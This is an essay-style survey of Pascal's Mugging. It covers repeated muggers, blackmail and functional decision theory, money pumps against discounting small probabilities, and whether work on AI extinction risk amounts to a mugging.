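*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger can repeat his offer until the victim has nothing left. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, one reader imagines someone who owns all the money in the world and spends it, $10 at a time, on one-in-a-quadrillion chances. This person would still have about a 94% chance of running out of money before winning.

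That calculation treats each payment as having an independent chance of success. But if the powers don't exist, every payment fails, and liars who come because they have heard that Pascal pays don't make the powers any more likely to exist.

Suppose, then, that the total chance of any mugger being genuine stays at 10^-16, however many turn up, and that at most one of them is. Each promises 10^18 happy days and takes a wallet worth 1 util. If Pascal's policy is to pay all k of them, its expected utility is

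10^-16 × 10^18 − k = 100 − k

With one mugger, the policy of paying is worth 99 utils, as in Bostrom's dialogue. With a hundred muggers, Pascal breaks even, and with more he loses by the mugger's own arithmetic, though the muggers can offset this by promising larger rewards.

| Days each mugger promises | Value of paying k muggers | Number of muggers at which Pascal breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 − k | 100 |
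| 10^20 | 10,000 − k | 10,000 |
| 10^30 | 10^14 − k | 100 trillion |
| A googolplex | 10^(googol − 16) − k | 10^(googol − 16) |

There is also a limit to what the muggers can take. If Pascal has 20,000 happy days left to live, he can't lose more than 20,000 utils to them, and any promise above 2 × 10^20 days outweighs that. An expected utility maximiser should count the harm of being exploited, but that harm alone can't outweigh a promise that has no limit.

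Going broke has another drawback, which does grow with the promised reward. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that a Pascal who has given everything to charlatans can't pay an honest mugger who comes later. Suppose he can afford 20,000 payments and a million muggers come. If he pays the first 20,000, he has only a 2% chance of paying the genuine one, if there is one. This gives him good reason to save his money for the most credible muggers, but not to refuse everyone, since he would then have no chance of paying the genuine one.

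Pascal might pay only muggers who can prove their powers, which would keep most liars away. But this policy fails once the promises get large. If half of all genuine Operators wouldn't bother to prove their powers, paying everyone gives him an extra 5 × 10^-17 chance of the reward. That chance is worth 50 utils for a promise of 10^18 days, and a larger promise can make it worth more than all the wallets he would lose to liars.

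The policy also adds less than it seems to. If there is a 10^-16 chance that one of 1,000 identical-looking muggers is genuine, each has a 10^-19 chance. An offer of 10^18 days then has an expected value of a tenth of a util, and Pascal should refuse it without considering any policy. He could also pay the first mugger, before others hear that he pays, and turn the crowd away afterwards. He needs a policy only if he couldn't stop paying once he had started.

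### Threats and gifts

A habit of refusing affects people who make threats differently. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* compares each option with a default, roughly what would have happened if the other person had left you alone. A blackmailer leaves you only options worse than the default. The target of Yudkowsky's mugger must either lose five dollars or risk 3^^^^3 deaths, and would have been better off never meeting him. Bostrom's Pascal can keep his wallet and be exactly where he was before.

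*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* concludes that the threat version is easy to solve if Pascal commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. A mugger who wants money has no reason to threaten someone who will never pay. Refusing an offer doesn't help in the same way. If an Operator is selling happy days and Pascal declines to buy, the Operator won't give them away for free, so Pascal misses out on them if the offer was genuine.

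You can commit yourself in advance to not giving in, for example by leaving your wallet at home. A machine might be able to go further by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI whose utility function values only paperclips. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. Even a credence of 10^-12 in the threat could be enough to make the AI comply, so it might change its utility function in advance so that complying is no longer worthwhile.

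You can also choose by policy without binding yourself in advance. You respond in whichever way would have the best results, including its effects on anyone who predicts your response. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops this into a general theory. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed function and chooses the best output, given that other people may have worked out the same function. If a blackmailer predicts perfectly and threatens only people who would pay, an agent who would refuse never receives a threat.

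Yudkowsky's mugger may threaten even people who are known to refuse. Suppose there is a 10^-16 chance that a genuine Matrix Lord would threaten you if you were known to pay, and that one in a million of these beings would also threaten you if you were known to refuse, and would then carry out the threat. As a known refuser, you still face a 10^-22 chance of the killings. If the threat is against 10^24 people, that is 100 expected deaths, and the mugger can always threaten more people. Committing to refuse removes nearly all the danger, but the remaining expected deaths still outweigh five dollars.

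Paying isn't safe either, since some Matrix Lords might take the money and kill the people anyway. Suppose that 1% would.

| Policy | Chance that the killings happen | Expected deaths from a threat against 10^24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10^-22 | 100 |
| Pay | 10^-18 | 1 million |

On these figures, refusing is 10,000 times safer however many people the mugger threatens. Committing to refuse can therefore be the better choice even when the threat is against 3^^^^3 people, provided that a reputation for paying attracts more killings than the payments prevent. Nobody knows whether it does, so the 2010 post's solution depends on a guess about the Matrix Lords' motives. If one Matrix Lord in ten would ignore your reputation, refusing would leave a 10^-17 chance of the killings, and paying would be ten times safer.

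You also can't deter a threat that has already arrived. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a case where a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. He thinks you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory implies that you should refuse, which he calls insane. Its defenders can answer that people who would refuse seldom get such threats, but that is little help to someone who has already received one.

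*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a harsher case. Omega, a predictor, puts a bomb in the left-hand of two boxes only if he predicts you will take the right-hand one, which is safe but costs a fee. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the box with the bomb, since a person with that policy would almost always find the box empty and save the fee.

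This policy is best only if dying is less than about 10^24 times as bad as paying the fee. If the bomb would kill 3^^^^3 people, the same calculation would favour paying. Choosing by policy changes which probabilities and effects go into the sum, but a large enough number can still dominate it.

Someone who refuses threats also has to recognise them. In Yudkowsky's later version, a stranger offers to save 3^^^^3 people for five dollars. If those people were already in danger, this is an offer of help, but if the stranger put them in danger, it is a threat. The victim can't tell which from the offer, and a mugger who knows that people refuse threats will describe his threat as a rescue.

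### A money pump for people who refuse

If being exploitable counts against people who pay, it should count against people who refuse too. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who treat small probabilities as zero are open to a money pump, in which they are certain to lose. A version in Kosonen's thesis works against tail discounting, which ignores a gamble's most extreme outcomes.

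Suppose Pascal ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of every gamble, and values each dollar equally. He holds a ticket that depends on an event with a 2% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, he gets $1. If it does, he must toss a coin, and he gets $1 on heads or loses $1,000,000 on tails.

1. Before anyone knows whether the event will happen, an exploiter offers Pascal a lock. For half a cent, he can keep the ticket exactly as it is and receive no further offers.
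2. If Pascal declines the lock and the event happens, the exploiter will offer to cancel the coin toss, leaving him with nothing won or lost.

Pascal foresees that he would accept the second offer if it came, because an even chance of losing a million dollars is far too large to ignore. If he declines the lock, he therefore has a 98% chance of getting $1 and otherwise gets nothing.

| Plan | No event (98%) | Event, heads (1%) | Event, tails (1%) | Value to Pascal |
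|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the lock, keep the toss | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 | $1 |
| Buy the lock | $0.995 | $0.995 | −$1,000,000.005 | $0.995 |
| Decline the lock, cancel the toss | $1 | 0 | 0 | about $0.990 |

He buys the lock, because $0.995 is more than $0.990. But he could have kept the same ticket for free by declining both offers, so he is half a cent worse off in every case. He has also paid to lose the option of cancelling the toss, and would have done the same if tails had cost him a trillion dollars.

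Foresight doesn't help Pascal, since he buys the lock only because he looks ahead. If he ignored the future, he would decline the lock but lose money to the same trades in reverse. Starting with the bottom row of the table, he would pay half a cent for the original ticket, which looks better to him. If the event happened, he would cancel the toss and be back where he started, minus the fee.

He could instead be resolute, making a plan to decline both offers and sticking to it. He would then never pay the fee. But if the event happened, he would have to go through with a toss that might win him $1 or cost him $1,000,000, even though he could cancel it for free. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this. Defenders of resolute choice can reply that keeping a plan sometimes means doing what would be foolish on its own. Kosonen answers that even a resolute person could not reasonably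 go this far, especially since the possible loss can be as large as you like.

Kosonen notes that judging similar choices together, as Monton and Nicholas Smith suggest, doesn't help here. Over the whole plan, the chance of losing the million is 1%, so Pascal ignores it and ranks keeping the toss as the best plan. He would still have to be resolute to carry it out.

Kosonen also considers a rule against paying for any plan you could keep for free. It stops this money pump, but in another version the exploiter offers the same gamble at two prices. The cheaper one comes with a later offer that Pascal knows he would accept, so to avoid that offer he buys the more expensive one. Since he didn't already own the gamble, the rule doesn't stop him from paying twice as much as he needed to.

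A discounter might say that Pascal never had the option of keeping the ticket for free, because he knew he would cancel the toss. Kosonen replies that this is the flaw in his preferences, since someone with different ones could have kept it. A discounter might also object that if Pascal broke his own rule by declining the lock, he couldn't count on following the rule afterwards. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) build a money pump that avoids this objection, but their target is ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. The objection is weak in Pascal's case anyway, because he doesn't need to be perfectly rational to avoid an even chance of losing a million dollars.

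The pump is less dangerous at realistic thresholds, since Pascal's fee can't be much more than the threshold times the prize. With Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16, the exploiter would need a prize of about 2 × 10^15 utils to collect a single util. But Kosonen argues that the preferences are irrational, and that argument doesn't depend on the size of the fee.

A mugger would gain much more from another of Kosonen's schemes. Suppose Pascal ignores any chance below Monton's threshold, and his chance of receiving a promised 10^18 days is just below it. Evidence that raised this chance by 10^-22 could bring it to the threshold. The promise would then be worth 500 utils to him instead of nothing, so he would give up almost 500 happy days for the evidence. If he maximised expected utility, the evidence would be worth only a ten-thousandth of a util to him. Kosonen finds this less worrying than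 the pump with the lock, because Pascal at least gets a slightly better chance in return.

### What counts as being exploited?

Strictly, money-pumped agents give up something they could have kept and get nothing in return. Bostrom's Pascal doesn't fit this description, because he gets a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 happy days for his wallet. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* nevertheless calls the mugging a kind of money pump, and Kosonen allows that it can come arbitrarily close to one. By promising a larger reward, the mugger can get the wallet in exchange for as small a chance of that reward as he likes. But any chance above zero is something, so a fanatic can deny that Pascal has given his money away for nothing.

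Even a certain loss may not prove that someone is irrational. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead, because the exploiter keeps making new offers. A resolute person could resist it, but Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires resoluteness, and he doubts that being exploitable shows that a person is irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) describe agents who always choose an option that is better whatever happens, yet whose repeated choices leave them open to a money pump. They conclude that if no way out of these cases works, money pump arguments are invalid.

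If a probable loss counts as exploitation, then Pascal is exploited, but so are many sensible people. Someone who insures a house for 50 years against a fire with a one in 1,000 chance each year is about 95% likely never to make a claim. People who ignore small probabilities can also face probable losses. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a friend who treats a one in 20 chance as zero. You roll a 20-sided die with him, paying him a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and taking everything he owns on a 20. He expects only to gain pennies, but he has a 99.4% chance of ruin within 100 rolls.

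The mugging seems to differ from insurance because somebody intends Pascal to lose. By promising enough, an exploiter can make an expected utility maximiser choose the worse of any two outcomes, and he never has to keep the promise. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan regards this as a loss of agency, because the victim's choices serve the exploiter's goals instead of the victim's.

The risk of exploitation is a good reason to be wary of muggers, but Pascal's problem doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* supposes that the next rock he sees might be a superpowerful alien with demands. The same arithmetic can favor leaving the rock money, even though no other mugger would learn that Pascal pays.

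## How does a mugging differ from preventing an unlikely catastrophe?

Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should leave money for a rock in case the rock is an alien. Some people dismiss appeals to prevent human extinction just as quickly, and call them Pascal's muggings because the stakes are so large. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that people now use his term for the feeling of being mugged by a high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not the appeal depends on a low probability. He says this makes him regret inventing the term.

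Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar habit in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). When someone mentioned the huge payoff if cryonics worked (the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that future medicine can revive them), others called the argument a form of Pascal's Wager. But a large payoff doesn't make a claim improbable, and in his view the Wager fails because its probability is low, so a critic of cryonics has to show that it is unlikely to work. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* adds that people tend to use the label when a conclusion would require them to change their lives, even if the risk is around 10%.

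Yudkowsky meant the term "Pascal's mugging" for cases involving numbers like a googolplex, and he thinks nothing we could do within the visible universe raises the same problem. His rough intuition is that if the whole future depends on what people do before machine intelligence takes off, people alive now should expect to find plenty of "medium-sized" chances to affect it and don't need to pursue tiny ones. He supports this partly with his calculation that ordinary experience can overcome a prior probability of 10^-68.

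### One in a million

If low probability makes an appeal Pascalian, there should be some probability below which the label applies. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* notes that few people have tried to specify it. The 2022 essay that estimated the danger of crossing a road without looking cautiously suggests that risks of at least one in a million aren't Pascalian, because societies routinely guard against them.

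Its main example is aviation. Airliners can fly on one engine if another fails, and pilots practise for this and plan for it before each take-off. The essay says that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and puts the risk for a typical flight at between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. If the rate is per engine, a two-hour flight with two engines has a risk of one in 100,000, and a ten-hour flight one in 20,000, so one in 10,000 is too high for a typical flight. The essay also dates the last fatal crashes from engine failure to the 1990s, but a Dana Air jet crashed in Lagos in 2012 after losing power in both engines.

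These slips don't affect the conclusion that such crashes happen on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights in a normal year, so a rate of one in a million would mean more than 30 such crashes a year. A single pilot's training removes only a small part of this tiny risk, yet nobody considers the training a case of Pascal's mugging.

Asteroids are another example. Most people are glad that astronomers look for dangerous ones, although the chance of an impact large enough to kill off humanity is only between one in ten million and one in a million per century, according to the essay. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, and one impact in 66 million years comes to 1.5 in a million per century, which is close to the top of that range.

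An election shows that even much smaller probabilities can be worth acting on. With n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the race is. With ten million voters, this is between one in ten million and one in a million. If the better government would be worth $100 to each voter, it would be worth $1 billion in total, and a one in ten million chance of bringing it about is worth $100. The number of voters cancels out, so voters in an election with 10^17 voters would have the same reason to vote, even though each would have about a 10^-17 chance of deciding the result, which is less than Pascal's credence in the mugger.

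### What supports the figure

A reader of the 2022 essay concluded that the evidence behind a small probability matters more than its size. Suppose humanity's future were safe unless one particular person won next week's lottery. The chance of that would be small, but anyone could calculate it, and it would be reasonable to buy that person's ticket. Pascal has no comparable basis for his figure of 10^-16.

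Poor evidence alone does not justify refusing, because an unsupported estimate can be too low as well as too high. Pascal also needs a reason to think that extravagant estimates are usually too high, such as the one behind Karnofsky's adjustment. The 2022 essay recommends building this suspicion into the estimate, lowering it by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then acting on the result.

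Extinction from AI is harder to classify than a lottery or an engine failure, because nobody can count past cases. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies the distinction between risk and uncertainty to estimates of this danger. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *X-risk agnosticism*, recommends spreading one's credence over several ways of estimating the danger. Humanity's record of survival suggests that extinction is unlikely, while many AI experts are very worried. Someone who can't rule out the gloomier approaches has to give them some weight. Chappell compares the situation to living near a nuclear power plant, where you would want safety engineers even if the chance of a disaster in your lifetime was below one in 1,000.

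The mugger could make the same appeal to uncertainty, since Pascal can't rule out every theory on which the mugger is telling the truth. So Chappell needs the gloomy approaches to be much more credible than the Seventh Dimension. They are, because they rely on things we know exist, such as AI systems and companies trying to make them more capable.

The cases also differ in how much investigation could change the probability. When astronomers find that none of the large asteroids they track is heading for us, the estimated risk falls. Pascal could ask his mugger for a small miracle, but he would learn little from a refusal. If half of all genuine Operators disliked giving demonstrations, and no liar could give one, a refusal would only halve his credence that the mugger was genuine. Research on AI falls between these cases. Researchers can test today's systems for dangerous behaviour, but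 a reassuring result may not apply to more capable ones.

### The danger and the difference you make

People who work on AI safety often deny that it is a Pascal's mugging by saying that the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is high. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the relevant probability is instead the chance that your action prevents the catastrophe. Suppose that at the end of time God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. His reply fails because the chance that giving him your wallet would change the result could still be tiny.

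His reply is no reason to pay. Hell may be likely, but the chance that giving him your wallet will prevent it is minute, and only that chance belongs in the calculation. The same distinction applies to every case so far. The risk of an engine failure differs from the chance that one pilot's training prevents a crash, and the risk of an asteroid impact differs from the chance that a new telescope prevents one.

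Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each of them reduces it by

0.01 / 10,000 = 10^-6

or one in a million. It makes no difference whether they cut the risk from 90% to 89% or from 2% to 1%.

This is only an average. If 8,000 people could do all the useful work, the other 2,000 would add nothing. Some workers may do harm, since people in the field disagree about which projects increase the danger. If six in ten workers each reduced the risk by one in a million, and the other four each increased it by the same amount, the average reduction would be one in five million. Someone deciding whether to join needs to estimate what one more person would add, which could be far more or far less than the average.

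Thornley thinks the chance that you personally avert a catastrophe is high enough, because the situation is still open and you are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the important decisions. This closeness is weak support for any particular probability, since almost everyone is about that close to a president and few people have changed a president's mind.

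A commenter replied that the argument is often about what a government should do. Thornley agreed that a high p(doom) nearly settles that question, because it is reasonable to assume that a government could reduce a large risk. He thinks the assumption that one person could do so is doubtful enough that it should be stated explicitly.

Another commenter changed the story so that many people's wallets together are certain to make God's coin land heads. If each person refuses because their own wallet hardly matters, everyone goes to hell, so it must be a mistake for each of them to refuse out of worry about being mugged. Bostrom's mugger is different because if he has no powers, every wallet is wasted. Efforts to reduce AI risk may also all fail for a shared reason, such as the problem being too hard to solve in time, but few people would put the chance of any success as low as 10^-16.

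The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in Thorstad (2025), *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That is an average of 10^-14 per dollar. At that rate, the five dollars that Yudkowsky's mugger demands would buy a 5 × 10^-14 chance of averting one. This is 500 times Pascal's credence in Bostrom's mugger but still far below one in a million.

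### A pint to save humanity

A mugger can also use respectable estimates. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020), a mugger approaches a modern descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks him for a pint of beer. The mugger has brought printed extracts from academic work on humanity's future, including an estimate that there could be about ten quadrillion (10^16) future lives if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people on it at any one time.

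The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, and this pint would keep the laboratory open. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plague is real. The expected number of lives saved is

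10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10

Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out from some other cause before the billion years are up. He buys the beer anyway, because that still leaves a tenth of a life for the price of a pint. If a life has 20,000 days, that is 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly says 200).

Several earlier defences don't work here. Pascal's credence of 10^-15 is twice Monton's threshold, so that threshold doesn't allow him to ignore the possibility. Kaczmarek would let people refuse offers that depend on magic but not bets on snow in Los Angeles. A brewery with an unpaid bill is more like the snow case, so this defence doesn't apply either.

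The mugger then warns Pascal that the future will mug him for the rest of his life, because every choice might slightly change the risk of extinction. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 10^-20 in that risk is worth two days of someone's life. Even the choice between two shops matters, because Pascal might collide with an envoy on the way to one of them and set off a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop on that route has calming blue packaging and its rival has fierce orange, so helping the blue shop stay in business might prevent a politician from making a rash decision. He suggests treating the two risks as equal, but the mugger says that two equally silly stories needn't be equally probable, and that the slightest difference should decide Pascal's choice.

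Hiller and Hasan reply in a footnote that their argument about cancellation defeats Balfour's only where the risks on both sides are symmetrical. They think at least some are, so they reject his conclusion. Symmetry is plausible for the packaging, because Pascal has no evidence about how its colour will affect world politics. It is less plausible for reckless driving, because he has evidence that it makes a collision with an envoy more likely. But he already had a good reason to drive carefully.

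Cancellation doesn't justify refusing to buy the pint, because the mugger has told Pascal which choice will save humanity. Pascal's best reply is probably that he has better uses for £2. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, donating it to reduce the risk from AI would have more than a 2 × 10^-14 chance of averting a catastrophe, over 20 times the chance he assigns to the pint saving humanity. An expected utility maximiser should therefore refuse to buy the pint. But by the same reasoning, Pascal should also donate each further £2 rather than spend it on himself.

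### How much can one per cent support?

All these calculations assume that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. Thorstad doubts this. He criticises longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority today, for relying on what he calls the time of perils hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay very low.

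The table shows why the hypothesis matters. It assumes that humanity survives this century and that no future lasts longer than a billion years, or ten million centuries.

| Risk of extinction in the Nth century, if humanity reaches it | Chance of lasting a billion years | Expected centuries, counting this one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | practically 0 | 5 |
| 1/N | 1 in 10 million | 17 |
| 1/N² | about one half | 5 million |

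If the risk stays at 20%, preventing one catastrophe gains only a few centuries before the next one, compared with millions in the last row.

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell argues that it isn't enough for Thorstad to show that the hypothesis is probably false. Suppose you give 99% credence to the first row and 1% to the last. The expected length of the future is then about 50,000 centuries. Nearly all of that comes from the last row, so it would be a mistake to calculate the expected value from the most likely row alone.

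A commenter on Chappell's essay worried that even 1% might be overconfident, because it means taking seriously the idea that the risk will become extraordinarily small. He withdrew the objection when he noticed that the expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk in century N falls only as fast as 1/N. This helps less than it seems to, because the table shows that the expected length is only 17 centuries if the future is limited to a billion years. But a risk of 1/N² is enough, and that doesn't seem wildly optimistic, since the risk is still one in 2,500 in the 50th century.

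Thorstad calls Chappell's kind of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that it assigns a probability to an ambitious claim without giving new evidence for it. Anybody can invent claims with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future will be tied up and have to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10^-100. Many such stories about the future exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who thinks the "time of perils" hypothesis should get a probability of 1% has to argue for it.

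He also warns that each use of the gambit lowers the combined probability. A defender of longtermism might use it for the time of perils, then for a huge future population, and then for the claim that tiny probabilities should count at all. Eight independent assumptions at 1% each have a combined probability of 10^-16, the same as Pascal's credence in his mugger. But the assumptions may support one another. For example, settling around many stars could both lower the risk of extinction and increase the population, so multiplying separate probabilities might give too low a result.

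Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread his essay, which explained how expected value works and left readers to supply their own probabilities. He does think the time of perils is far more credible than the carols, and *X-risk agnosticism* gives two reasons the danger might fall. People may spread out so widely that no single disaster can reach them all, or safe AI may improve our defences more than our weapons. Another commenter points out that the carols story is much more specific, and that people have a lasting motive to avoid extinction but none to bring about endless carols.

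This seems the best reply to Thorstad's comparison, though it doesn't establish the 1% figure. Chappell is right that the hypothesis can't be dismissed just because it is probably false, but someone still has to defend whatever probability is assigned to it, as Thorstad says.

The argument turns into a mugging when the stakes keep growing and the probability doesn't shrink to match. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of a future with 10^52 happy people at one in 10,000. On that estimate, even a 10^-20 reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth 10^28 lives. The blogger then suggests that a one in a trillion chance of exponentially more minds would be worth far more. Bostrom's mugger raised his offer in the same way. Chappell doesn't follow the argument this far, because he gives muggers' claims a vanishingly small credence.

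### Four cases compared

The table applies the proposed marks of a mugging to four cases, along with the question of whether many people's efforts would add up.

| | Bostrom's mugger | Asteroid survey | Vote among ten million | $5 to reduce AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the act to make the difference? | 10^-16 | At most about 10^-6 a century for the whole survey | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-14, using Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound |
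| What supports the figure? | The mugger's word | Craters and telescope data | Polls and past results | Arguments and expert judgement |
| Could investigation change it? | It could raise it but hardly lower it | Yes, in either direction | Yes, in either direction | Yes, but slowly |
| Is the opposite effect as likely? | Perhaps almost | No | No, if you have good reason to prefer one side | Probably not, but some projects may do harm |
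| Would many people's efforts add up? | Not if he has no powers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the problem is solvable |

The survey and the vote differ from the mugging on every question except the size of the probability, and they are still at least a billion times more likely to make a difference. The donation is the disputed case. Its probability is closer to the mugger's than to the vote's, and it rests on much weaker evidence than a poll. If there is also only a 1% chance that a long future would follow, the chance that five dollars secures one is 5 × 10^-16, which is Monton's threshold. For a government spending $1 billion, the same calculation gives a chance of one in ten million. Anyone who ignores tiny probabilities therefore has to decide whether to judge the donation alone or as part of the larger effort.

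None of these questions would help Pascal if the mugger proved his powers and promised the happy days only if a coin landed heads 53 times in a row. Pascal would know the odds and nothing would offset the prize, so he would still have to decide whether such a small chance was worth his wallet.
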